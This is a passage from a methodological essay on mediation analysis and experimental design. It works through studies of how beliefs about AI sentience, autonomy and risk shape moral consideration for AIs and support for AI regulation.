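The parallel design's table contains the same comparison for the chatbot. The voice has an effect of 20 points when participants judge the chatbot's feelings for themselves and 5 points when a text has settled the question. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen call the difference the eliminated effect:

eliminated effect = total effect − effect with the mediator fixed

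Researchers can calculate it without measuring perceived feelings at all, and without the no-interaction assumption. But it is the sum of two things:

eliminated effect = indirect effect + interaction

The interaction part arises because the voice may affect people who see feelings in the chatbot differently from people who don't. Suppose half the participants see feelings in the chatbot whichever voice they hear, and the other half never do. The voice then changes nobody's belief, so the indirect effect is zero. Suppose also that the emotional voice raises moral consideration by 20 points among those who see feelings, because it reminds them that the chatbot could suffer, and has no effect on the rest. The total effect is then 10 points.

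| Belief that the text produces | Effect of voice | Eliminated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has no feelings | 0 points | 10 points |
| The chatbot has feelings | 20 points | −10 points |

The eliminated effect is large in both rows, with opposite signs, even though the voice does not work by making people perceive feelings. Perceived feelings matter here because they determine who responds to the voice.

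Ceilings can cause the same confusion. If 95% of people grant moral consideration after reading that a flat-voiced chatbot has feelings, the emotional voice can add at most 5 points, so blocking will seem to remove most of the voice's effect even if the voice works in some other way. Conversely, if nobody believes the text, the voice will have the same effect with or without it, and the eliminated effect will be zero even if perceived feelings explain the voice's whole effect.

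In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) tested how often eliminated effects match indirect effects. They repeated a study in which voters chose between invented mayoral candidates, with the candidate's party as the mediator. Before collecting data, they made six predictions about indirect effects, assuming that the eliminated effects in the earlier study reflected those indirect effects. They found support for three of the six predictions.

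The roughly 4,500 participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One group chose between candidates whose party was stated, another chose between candidates whose party was not stated, and the third guessed the party of candidates when it was not stated. Participants guessed that 70% of Black candidates were Democrats, compared with 30% of White candidates. The estimated indirect effect of a candidate's race was large, positive among Democratic participants and negative among Republican ones. Political experience also had a positive eliminated effect, especially among Democrats, but its indirect effects were very small.

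In the chatbot study, one group would hear a voice and say whether the chatbot has feelings. Another would hear a voice, read a text about feelings and answer the question about moral consideration. Nobody would answer both questions, so asking about feelings couldn't influence the moral answers. The analysis combines the two groups' averages:

| Voice | Belief about feelings | Share granting moral consideration |
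|---|---|---|
| Emotional | As after the emotional voice | 0.50 × 75 + 0.50 × 25 = 50% |
| Emotional | As after the flat voice | 0.20 × 75 + 0.80 × 25 = 35% |

The difference is again 15 points. The key assumption is principal ignorability, which means that among participants with the same measured characteristics, how the voice affects their beliefs must be unrelated to how much moral consideration they would give a chatbot with a particular voice and particular feelings. The earlier example with opposite effects violates this assumption because the people who find the emotional voice fake are also the ones who dislike machines with feelings.

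Researchers can test part of the assumption by adding a third group, who hear only the voice and answer the moral question. In the example with opposite effects, the combined averages would predict that the voice has no total effect, while the third group would show an effect of one point. Aklin and colleagues found such discrepancies. Among Democratic participants, their calculation predicted less support for White candidates and more for Black candidates than they measured in the third group, so it overstated the total effect of race. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is principal ignorability, the exclusion restriction or the statistical model.

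### Adding and removing parts of the treatment

Researchers can also vary the treatment instead of changing the mediator directly. *Mechanisms*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, illustrates mechanisms with limes, which prevent scurvy because they contain vitamin C. A doctor who suspected this could compare limes, limes without their vitamin C, and vitamin C alone. In *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, Bullock and Green call this approach implicit mediation analysis. Researchers add or remove features of the treatment that should affect some mediators and not others.

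An emotional chatbot voice is warmer and more varied than a flat one, and it may contain sighs or a tremble that suggest distress. Researchers could randomly assign participants to hear a flat voice, a warm voice without signs of distress, or a warm voice with them. If only the last raises moral consideration for the chatbot, that is evidence that participants are responding to feelings they perceive in it rather than to a more pleasant voice.

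Randomisation identifies the total effect of each version without further assumptions. Choosing between explanations of that effect requires a further assumption, because a tremble might also hold people's attention or make the recording seem more human. The blog Data Colada describes Bullock and Green's proposal as running several manipulations that are expected to differ in intensity, which gives researchers more than one comparison.

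With enough versions, researchers can estimate the contribution of each mediator. Suppose that there are two mediators, perceived feelings and liking for the chatbot, and that the voices have these average effects compared with the flat voice:

| Version | Perceived feelings | Liking | Moral consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm voice | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Warm voice with signs of distress | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

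If f and l are the effects of one point of perceived feelings and one point of liking:

0.5f + 1.0l = 0.4

1.0f + 0.5l = 0.5

The solution is f = 0.4 and l = 0.2. Perceived feelings would account for half of the effect of the warm voice (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2) and four fifths of the effect of the voice with signs of distress. The calculation doesn't compare people who happened to perceive more or less feeling in the same voice, so it avoids the confounding in a measured-mediator design. But it assumes that the voices work only through these two mediators, and that f and l are the same for everyone. Estimating the effect of a third mediator would require at least a third version of the voice.

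### Which assumptions are easier to defend?

The main argument for these designs is that researchers have some control over whether the assumptions hold. They can do little about how people who see feelings in a chatbot differ from those who don't, but they write the text or task that has to satisfy the exclusion restriction. They can test several versions, check which other beliefs each one changes, and hide the manipulation's connection to the moral question. Imai and colleagues make this argument and hope that better technology and inventive experiments will make credible manipulations more common.

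Critics reply that researchers are replacing one untestable assumption with others. Opening the discussion of the paper, Fabrizia Mealli argues that how someone's beliefs respond to a treatment is a characteristic of that person, much like those they had before the study. Changing the belief from outside is then like changing the person, and can hardly leave everything else the same. Some people may also be unable to hold the required belief. If someone can't hear a sobbing voice without sensing pain, it is unclear what "their reaction without perceived pain" would mean. Mealli thinks the designs are most convincing when the manipulation does not involve people directly, as with the résumés. Blackwell and colleagues also note that implicit mediation requires strong assumptions of its own.

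*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) still lists designing experiments that can uncover mediation as an open problem. *Advances in Experimental Mediation Analysis* (2021), however, concludes that such experiments are hard to do but that some can be informative.

The criticisms apply to claims about the indirect effect and have much less force against simpler conclusions from the same experiments. Brian Egleston, another discussant, points out that cancer researchers often want to know what happens when a drug blocks a pathway, not how much of the disease naturally arises through it. A regulator might similarly want to know what would happen if emotional-sounding chatbots had to carry a notice saying they have no feelings. In the parallel design's table, such a notice lowers the share granting moral consideration from 50% to 25%. Random assignment identifies that effect, even if the notice also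 changes how intelligent or trustworthy the chatbot seems.

Explaining how the voice works requires the exclusion restriction in every design below, so the third column gives the main further assumption.

| Design | What it estimates | Key further assumption | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experiments | Average effect of X on M, and of M on Y | To multiply them: the two effects are uncorrelated across people | Randomise the voice for some people and a text about feelings for others |
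| Parallel | Indirect effect, or bounds on it | No interaction for any person; without this, only bounds | Randomise the voice alone in one group, and both voice and text in another |
| Crossover | Indirect effect | Nothing carries over between sessions | Play the other voice later, holding the first belief about feelings fixed |
| Encouragement | Effect of M among compliers; with X randomised too, bounds on the indirect effect | The nudge pushes nobody the wrong way | Ask people to write about hearing emotion in a voice |
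| Blocking | Eliminated effect | To read it as an indirect effect: no interaction | Compare the effect of the voice with and without a text that settles the question of feelings |
| Separate guesses about M | Indirect effect | Principal ignorability | Ask one group about feelings and another about moral consideration |
| Implicit mediation | Total effect of each version of X | To infer a mechanism: each added feature changes only the intended mediators | Add signs of distress to a warm voice |

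## What have experiments found when they change beliefs about AI?

Researchers have tried to change the two beliefs that attitude surveys focus on, which are that AI can feel and that AI is dangerous. In four experiments with 2,702 US adults, Pauketat and colleagues described a fictional assistant called Corion, which does calculations, solves problems and summarises information.

In Experiment 1, a random half of the participants read that Corion was autonomous. It could turn itself on, and it had once stopped its calculations to read about wind when a cool breeze entered the room. The other half read that Corion could do nothing until someone turned it on. Experiment 2 had different participants. A random half read that Corion was sentient, had a wide range of moods, and had felt intense pleasure in the breeze. The other half read that it sensed and felt nothing. Everyone then read that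 Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

Participants rated Corion's mind, sentience and autonomy from 0 to 100. They also answered questions about AI in general on a seven-point scale. The table gives the effects of the sentience text in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

| Outcome in Experiment 2 | Effect of the sentience text |
|---|---|
| Corion's perceived sentience | 2.91 |
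| Corion's perceived mind | 2.14 |
| Corion's perceived autonomy | 1.64 |
| Moral consideration: AIs deserve good treatment | 0.24 |
| Moral consideration: fairness applies to AIs | 0.26 |
| AI may harm people | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.30 |

Average perceived sentience was 69 among people who read that Corion was sentient and 6 among the rest. The two measures of moral consideration were only 0.3 to 0.4 points higher in the first group, on seven-point scales, and the effect on good treatment was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

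The experimental effect was smaller than the survey correlations suggested. In the 2022 survey by Pauketat and Anthis, people who saw more mind in current AIs tended to be less supportive of excluding AIs from fair treatment (r = −0.41). If that correlation were entirely causal, raising perceived mind by 2.14 standard deviations should raise the fairness measure by about 0.88, but the actual effect was 0.26.

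One explanation is that the survey correlation comes mostly from confounding or from moral views that affect mind perception. But the experiment might understate the effect of seeing a mind in AI. Participants had just read that Corion had moods, so they may have given high sentience ratings only because they remembered the story. And the moral questions were about all AIs, not just Corion, so someone could become convinced that Corion deserves kindness and still answer that question thinking that a real chatbot feels nothing.

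### Separating sentience from autonomy

The sentience text also raised Corion's perceived autonomy by 37 points out of 100, although it contained nothing about autonomy. We therefore can't tell from Experiment 2 whether perceived sentience or perceived autonomy changed the moral answers. As a test of perceived sentience alone, the experiment violates the exclusion restriction.

Experiments 3 and 4 used a crossed design to reduce this problem. Everyone read about both capacities, and the researchers randomised each one separately. A quarter of participants read that Corion was both sentient and autonomous, a quarter that it was neither, and the rest that it was one but not the other. Participants no longer had to guess whether a sentient assistant was also autonomous. Experiment 4 had twice as many people as Experiment 3, and it left out the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" in case participants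 already understood those words differently.

The next table compares the designs. The values for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximations from the published test statistics.

| Effect in standard deviations | Experiment 1 or 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience text on perceived autonomy | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Autonomy text on perceived sentience | 1.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
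| Sentience text on good treatment of AIs | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Autonomy text on good treatment of AIs | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Crossing the texts removed about three quarters of each text's unwanted effect on the capacity it wasn't meant to change. The remaining effects are too small to explain the moral results. In Experiment 4, the autonomy text raised perceived autonomy by 2.54 standard deviations and good treatment by 0.24. The sentience text also raised perceived autonomy, by 0.42. At the same rate, that increase would account for only about 0.04 of the sentience text's 0.28 effect on good treatment.

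In the crossed design, the effect of the sentience text also depended on whether Corion was autonomous. The text raised good treatment by about 0.43 standard deviations when Corion was not autonomous, but by only about 0.12 when it was. Either capacity alone increased moral consideration, and adding the other made little further difference. An experiment that varies only sentience can't detect this interaction, and its result will depend on how autonomous participants already assume the AI to be.

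Other beliefs may still have changed along with perceived sentience. In a pilot study, participants associated sentience with free will, self-awareness, human-like intelligence and being alive. The experiments did not randomise any of these beliefs. We can conclude that describing an AI as sentient slightly raises moral consideration for AIs, but not that this happens because people believe the AI can feel.

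Pauketat and colleagues also report that sentience had a larger average effect on people's reactions than autonomy did (0.90 versus 0.70 across all outcomes). Much of that difference comes from ratings of Corion's mind. On the four outcomes about AI in general (good treatment, fairness, harm and bans), each text had an average effect of about 0.2.

### Who failed the attention check

In all four experiments, the researchers excluded participants who failed an attention check. The check used a slider like those in the questionnaires that followed the texts, so what people had read could have affected whether they passed.

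An invented example shows how such exclusions can bias a result. Suppose each group has 90 people who would give AIs a moral rating of 5 and 10 sceptics who would give a rating of 2, whichever text they read. The text has no effect, and both groups average 4.7. But if the sceptics in the sentience group find the text silly, stop concentrating and are excluded for failing the check, that group's average will rise to 5.0. The researchers would then find an effect of 0.3 points only because one group had lost its sceptics.

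The published figures for Experiment 4 give 114 failures in the group that read that Corion was neither sentient nor autonomous, compared with 9, 22 and 21 in the other groups. If 114 were correct, that group would have lost 23% of its members. In the worst case, where the excluded people held the most extreme views, this could bias a comparison with another group by about a third of a standard deviation, more than the average effect of sentience on good treatment.

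However, 114 is almost certainly a misprint for 14. The researchers recruited 1,530 people, lost 13 to a technical error and analysed 1,451. That leaves 66 exclusions, which matches the reported counts if 114 is read as 14 (14 + 9 + 22 + 21 = 66).

With the corrected figure, 5.7% of those who read that Corion was sentient failed the check, compared with 3.0% of those who read that it was not. A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred experiments, so the sentience text may have caused some people to fail. But the possible bias is now small. Even if the additional people who failed were those who would have given the lowest moral ratings, losing them would raise the group's average by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a quarter of the estimated effect.

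In Experiment 1, 14 people failed the attention check after reading that Corion was autonomous and 6 failed after reading that it was not, though chance could explain the difference. Placing the check before the text would prevent the text from affecting who fails. Researchers can also report the results with everyone included.

### Comparing 11 features at once

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, varied 11 features of AIs, compared with the two capacities that Pauketat and colleagues varied. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between descriptions with randomly combined features. Each of 1,163 Americans saw 13 pairs of AIs and chose which AI in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person saw only seven of the features, to keep the task manageable.

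| Feature, at its highest level compared with its lowest | Effect on being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body (compared with no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Exists for companionship (compared with entertainment) | 11.5 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
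| Behaves autonomously | 10.6 |
| Has a complex program | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence (to a great extent compared with somewhat) | 8.4 |

These numbers are average marginal component effects, which measure how much the probability of people choosing an AI changes when one of its features changes, averaged across the random combinations of the other features. Since people chose one AI from every pair, the average probability is 50%. The published effects imply that people chose AIs that express no emotions about 39% of the time and those that express emotions to a great extent about 61% of the time.

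An effect of 22 points therefore does not mean that emotional expression leads another 22% of people to grant an AI moral status. Someone who thinks there is nothing wrong with harming any AI still has to choose one AI from each pair, and may choose the more emotional one every time. The effects also depend on which combinations of features the researchers included. AIs that can't use language were as common in the experiment as fluent ones, but almost every chatbot is fluent. If emotional expression matters more in a fluent AI, the average will understate its effect for chatbots.

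Exclusions are less of a problem in this design. Ladak and colleagues dropped 37 people who failed attention checks, but each had seen many random combinations. Removing them changes whose opinions the study measures, but it doesn't make the people who judged emotional AIs systematically different from those who judged unemotional ones.

The effects are causal, but their explanation is open to debate. The researchers described behaviour, such as expressing emotions, because some people think that an AI can't have feelings. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether emotional AIs gained moral consideration because people thought they could feel. The results also fit poorly with the idea that the capacity to feel matters most. The 2007 study of mind perception classed moral judgement and the recognition of emotions as agency, yet both had larger effects in this experiment than trying to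 avoid damage, a behaviour that suggests a capacity for pain.

The researchers conclude in the published paper that people care most about AIs that seem friendly towards humans, perhaps because other AIs seem threatening. But *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an earlier version by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, interpreted the same data as evidence that people care about AIs to the extent that the AIs seem human. An AI that expresses emotions and makes moral judgements is both friendlier and more human-like, so the experiment can't show which of these matters.

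A conjoint experiment randomises the features of the things people judge, not their beliefs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, for example, uses a conjoint to study preferences for AI regulation, but asks respondents how risky they find AI before the conjoint begins. If respondents who find AI riskier prefer stricter rules in the conjoint, that is still a correlation.

### Why autonomy raised fear but not support for bans

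The Corion experiments also tested whether people who come to see AI as more harmful want more restrictions on it. Perceived harm correlated with support for bans on advanced AI at 0.45 to 0.58 in the four experiments, consistent with the survey correlation of 0.64 in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. The autonomy text significantly raised perceived harm in all three experiments that used it, but never significantly raised support for bans. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that beliefs about a single AI's capacities may have little effect on people's policy preferences.

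The effects on fear were too small for a good test of whether fear increases support for bans, even though this seems to be evidence that it does not. If the whole correlation between perceived harm and support for bans were causal, and autonomy affected support only by making AI seem more harmful, the expected effect on support would be the effect on perceived harm multiplied by the correlation.

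| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 254 | 1,451 |
| Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of harm with support for bans | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Expected effect on support for bans | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Observed effect on support for bans | 0.12 | Less than 0.01 in size |
| Margin of error (95%) | ±0.25 | ±0.10 |

The observed effect in Experiment 1 was not significant, but it was almost exactly what we would expect if fear fully explained support for bans. The observed effect in Experiment 4 was close to zero, but its margin of error easily includes the expected 0.06. An 80% chance of detecting the expected effects would have required about 1,500 people in Experiment 1 and more than 8,000 in Experiment 4. Combining all three experiments on autonomy would not help much, because the margin of error would be ±0.08, about as large as the average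 expected effect.

The autonomy text could also have made the assistant seem more useful, because it describes an assistant that sets its own goals. That would make people less willing to ban the assistant, which could partly cancel the effect of it seeming more dangerous.

The sentience text raised support for bans by 0.30 standard deviations in Experiment 2, lowered it by about 0.15 in Experiment 3 and had no detectable effect in Experiment 4. Chance would not readily explain differences this large. Pauketat and colleagues note that ChatGPT had been released by the time of Experiment 3, and that separating sentience from autonomy may also have changed how people reacted. If they had stopped after Experiment 2, they would have reported that perceived sentience increases support for bans.

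### Headlines about catastrophe

A better test would change perceived risk by more and use more people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none.

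The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The rise in the third experiment was 0.12 points, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

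That result is reassuring about distraction, but it makes the headlines less useful for studying how fear of extinction affects policy views. If people who read them wanted more regulation, it might be because they were worried about misinformation rather than extinction. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI development, but in their article they report only the effects on perceived risk.

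### Messages that changed policy views

Several experiments have measured people's policy views after they read a message about AI's risks. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) had Americans read about either AI's heavy use of electricity or its potential to save energy. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy fictitious political statements about AI and jobs. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (summarised in UC Merced, 2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that AI could cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Each experiment had a control group that read no such message.

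Sample sizes in the table include all the groups in each experiment.

| Message | Sample | Change in beliefs or concerns | Change in policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses as much electricity as whole countries (Brodeur and colleagues) | 2,142 | Expected effect of AI on the environment fell by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100 | Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5.4 points on the same kind of scale |
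| AI will destroy jobs, and we will protect workers (Battiston and colleagues) | 11,418 | Share mentioning job losses in written arguments rose by 12.1 percentage points | Share wanting politicians to intervene rose by 6.7 percentage points |
| AI will replace workers by a given year (Menon and Zhang) | 2,440 | Worry about job loss rose significantly only with the year 2060 | Hardly any |

As in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues on AI in schoolwork, randomisation makes these experiments good tests of the messages' effects. It does not show that perceived risk caused the changes in policy views, because each message could have changed those views in other ways.

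The pessimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues used combined a forecast of job losses with a politician's promise to protect workers. The promise alone might have persuaded people that intervention was possible or popular. Other people read an optimistic statement, which forecast new jobs and promised to promote AI. Their support for regulation, redistribution and education policies rose about as much as it did among those who read the pessimistic statement, although the effects on regulation were only marginally significant. This suggests that fear was not the only reason support rose. Reading any political statement about AI may have made people think that governments should do something.

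A threat to people's own jobs may have a different effect from a general forecast. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and an automation tax, but not for traditional redistribution. The videos change how capable AI seems as well as how threatening, so they do not isolate perceived risk either.

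Brodeur and colleagues provide better evidence that a belief about harm was involved, because their two messages pushed that belief in opposite directions.

| Message | Change in expected effect on the environment | Change in support for regulation | Regulation change per point of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy electricity use | −29.4 | +5.4 | −0.19 |
| Energy savings | +20.5 | −4.2 | −0.21 |

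The ratios are almost the same, as we would expect if both messages worked mainly by changing beliefs about the environment. But neither message's effect on support for regulation is estimated precisely. The energy savings message had no significant effect, and the electricity use message had one only in the one-sided test that the researchers had planned. Comparing the two messages with each other gives a firmer result, a 9.7-point difference in support for regulation, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points if the groups were about equal in size.

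The message about electricity use also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, so some of its effect on views about regulation may have come from a broader dislike of AI. The message about energy savings had no wider effect, which counts against this explanation, but it was only about AI in buildings, whereas the message about electricity use mentioned ChatGPT and AI in general.

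Exclusions may have affected the comparisons with the control group. Brodeur and colleagues dropped the fastest 5% of respondents in each group, then anyone who could not name the study's two topics. The fastest people in the message groups had probably skipped the text, but the control group had no text to skip, so the speed cutoff may have removed different kinds of people from each. The comparison between the two messages is safer because both groups had something to read.

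Even a large effect on support for regulation here would not tell us much about how fear of extinction affects that support. People who learn that data centres use a lot of electricity have an obvious reason to support environmental rules. Someone who comes to fear an AI takeover may want a ban, an international treaty or more safety research, or may decide that nothing will help.

### The cleanest message changed worry least

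Menon and Zhang came closest to changing only one thing. Their three forecasts had different dates, so comparing them largely holds constant the topic, the experts and the thought of losing a job. The researchers surveyed people in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog, and expected the nearer dates to increase demand for retraining programmes or a universal basic income.

But support for such policies barely changed. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that only the forecast for 2060, not those for nearer dates, significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible than a prediction of imminent disruption.

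This is weak evidence about whether worry affects policy views, for the same reason as the autonomy results. An experiment that changes worry only slightly can't show much about what worry does to those views. Researchers face a trade-off. A vivid message with a villain and a proposed remedy can change beliefs a great deal, but any effect on policy views then has many possible explanations. Comparing two versions of a message that differ only in a date rules out most of those explanations, but the difference may be too small to have any effect.

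Researchers could ease the trade-off by giving everyone the same article about an AI danger, with no policy proposals, and varying only the probability that experts assign to the danger, such as 1% or 30%. They would check that the higher number substantially raised perceived risk without changing trust in companies or beliefs about how useful AI is. Some people may still take the higher number as a sign that experts favour regulation, so it would help to ask respondents what they think experts want.

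Experiments that randomise several things separately could also help. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment scheduled for June 2026, researchers planned to randomly assign each person one of three videos and, independently, one of two versions of information about capital. The outcomes include expectations about the labour market and an index of support for AI regulation. If the videos and the information changed expectations by different amounts, the researchers could test whether policy views changed in proportion to expectations.

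### Messages that aim to mobilise people

Advocacy groups often want to know which message works, regardless of why it works. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI.

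The result could mean that people don't find extinction plausible, so the message doesn't frighten them, or that the message frightens them so much that they avoid the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues find the second explanation persuasive, citing research in which reminders of death make people defensive. They also suggest that people struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. A ranking of messages can't distinguish these explanations, which have different implications for whether raising perceived risk further would increase support for regulation.

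People who support a policy in a survey also may not act on that support. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three petitions about AI, but only about 3% did so on the petition website. Support for intervention and willingness to sign can even move in opposite directions. A balanced statement about AI's effects raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 4 percentage points, but statements that were not pessimistic, including this one, lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points.

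### How long the effects last

These survey experiments measured reactions in the same session as the message, often within minutes. People may still remember the wording and want their answers to be consistent with it. A fact about electricity use could fade from memory within days, or become more important to people as they notice similar stories in the news.

A longer and more intense experience has the same problem if researchers measure its effects immediately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 attendees who completed surveys before and after the event, the median estimated probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing this risk should be a global priority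 rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people.

The event probably caused most of the large change in risk estimates, since little else could have shifted so many people's estimates in one evening. But there was no randomised comparison group, and people who had just heard a forceful argument may have given higher numbers because they thought those were expected. The results also can't show much about the event's effect on policy support, because almost everyone already agreed that the risk should be a priority.

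Attendees with little prior knowledge changed their estimates most, with 60% raising them and none lowering them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may have learned more from the event, but they may also have held their original opinions less firmly, in which case their new ones could be just as easy to change. Brodeur and colleagues also leave open how long the effects they found last and what repeated exposure would do.

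## What does following the same people over time add?

Surveys with several waves can measure how opinion changes over months or years, which an experiment that ends in one session can't do. Many question new people each time, and these repeated cross-sections show how a population's average changes. Panel data, which come from questioning the same people each time, also show whose opinions changed and whether their other opinions changed too.

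The AIMS survey is a repeated cross-section because Anthis and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken an earlier wave. In late 2021, 50.7% of 1,232 US adults agreed that AI may be harmful to them personally. In spring 2023, 58.7% of 1,169 different adults agreed. This 8-point rise could mean that 8% of Americans became worried and nobody stopped worrying, or that 30% became worried and 22% stopped. The two waves also cannot show whether the people who became worried were the ones who came to want regulation.

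### What else changed around ChatGPT's release

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two AIMS waves. In the same interval, a Google engineer said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Comparing 2021 with 2023 gives the combined effect of all these events and any existing trend. With only two waves, researchers can't distinguish a jump in November 2022 from a steady rise, because a straight line fits any two points.

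The samples also differed. In the census estimates for the two waves, the share of adults aged 55 or over fell from 45% to 39%, although the population can't have become that much younger in 17 months. If older and younger adults differed by 10 points on some question, weighting to these estimates would shift the result by 0.6 points. That is far too little to explain the rise in perceived harm, but it could matter for smaller changes.

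Two analyses of the same data differ on how much changed. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, found significant changes in nine of 93 comparisons and advised caution about trends from two waves. They found a significant increase in moral consideration for only one of the 11 kinds of AI in those questions, animal-like companion robots. The later paper by Anthis and colleagues reports significant increases for ten of the 11.

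The later paper also reports that the average rating of AIs as "having feelings" rose from 33.7 to 36.5 out of 100, with p < 0.001. But the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 2.5 points for this 2.8-point rise, or a p-value of about 0.03. A panel of the same size would have measured the change more precisely, with a margin of about 1.6 points if people's answers in the two waves correlated at 0.6.

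The median forecast for the arrival of sentient AI fell from ten years in 2021 to five in 2023, but part of this apparent change may come from the questionnaire. In 2021, respondents had to type 0 if they thought sentient AI would never exist and −1 if they thought it already did. The 2023 survey reversed these codes. Anyone who overlooked the instructions and typed 0 to mean "now" would have been recorded as answering "never" in 2021 and "already exists" in 2023.

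### The Swiss survey

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They don't state whether anyone took part twice, but they used quotas to recruit a sample for each wave, collected answers anonymously and compared the waves with two-sample tests, which treat them as separate groups. The results are therefore repeated cross-sections, which can't show how individuals' attitudes changed.

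Respondents judged seven kinds of decision, including loans, hiring and medical diagnosis. On average across the seven, the share who found it "not acceptable at all" for AI to decide rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18.0% to 25.5%.

By the second wave, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT, so almost no one was left to show how opinion would have developed without it. Comparing the 45% who had tried it with the rest wouldn't solve this problem, because people who already liked AI were probably more likely to try it. Baumann and colleagues say their study does not clarify the causal mechanisms, though they think news about AI's failures probably contributed.

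They also conclude that existing gaps between groups widened. The published coefficients allow a direct test of this for medical diagnosis. Acceptance is measured on a five-point scale. The margins in the last column are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Gap in acceptance | 2022 | 2023 | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French speakers compared with German speakers | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.32 | ±0.38 |
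| Women compared with men | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.14 | ±0.29 |
| General education compared with a university degree | −0.28 | −0.49 | −0.21 | ±0.28 |

All three gaps were larger in 2023, but chance could explain each increase. The language gap was statistically significant in 2023 and not in 2022, but concluding that it grew requires a test of the difference between the two years' gaps.

### Events that reach only some people

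A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that affects some people and not others, in a way that resembles random assignment. Suppose a company releases a chatbot in one country but not in a similar neighbouring country. If worry about AI rises from 50% to 58% in the first and from 50% to 55% in the second, the estimated effect of the release is:

(58 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 3 percentage points

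This calculation, called difference-in-differences, removes any stable difference between the countries and any change that affected both equally. It assumes that worry would have risen by the same amount in both countries without the release. That assumption would be more believable if worry had changed by similar amounts in both countries over several earlier waves.

This method can't estimate ChatGPT's effect by comparing Switzerland's French- and German-speaking regions, because ChatGPT reached both. Acceptance of AI for medical diagnosis fell by 0.42 points among French speakers and by 0.13 among German speakers. The difference of 0.29 may be due to different coverage of AI in the French- and German-language media, as Baumann and colleagues suggest, or to chance.

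Another kind of natural experiment occurs when news of an AI accident breaks during a survey. Researchers can compare people who answered just before the news with those who answered just after. The two groups may not be alike, since people who respond to the first invitation are probably more interested in the subject than people who need three reminders. In a panel, researchers can check whether the groups already differed in an earlier wave.

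Even a perfect natural experiment of this kind would estimate the total effect of the news, not the effect of perceived risk alone. The experiments with risk messages have the same limitation.

### Subtracting each person's own average

With panel data, researchers can compare the same person's answers at different times. Suppose each point of perceived risk adds half a point to support for regulation, and a strong dislike of technology adds another two points. Four invented respondents answer in two waves.

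| Respondent | Dislike of technology | Perceived risk in waves 1 and 2 | Support in waves 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 5, then 6 | 5.5, then 6 |
| B | Strong | 6, then 6 | 6, then 6 |
| C | Weak | 2, then 3 | 2, then 2.5 |
| D | Weak | 3, then 3 | 2.5, then 2.5 |

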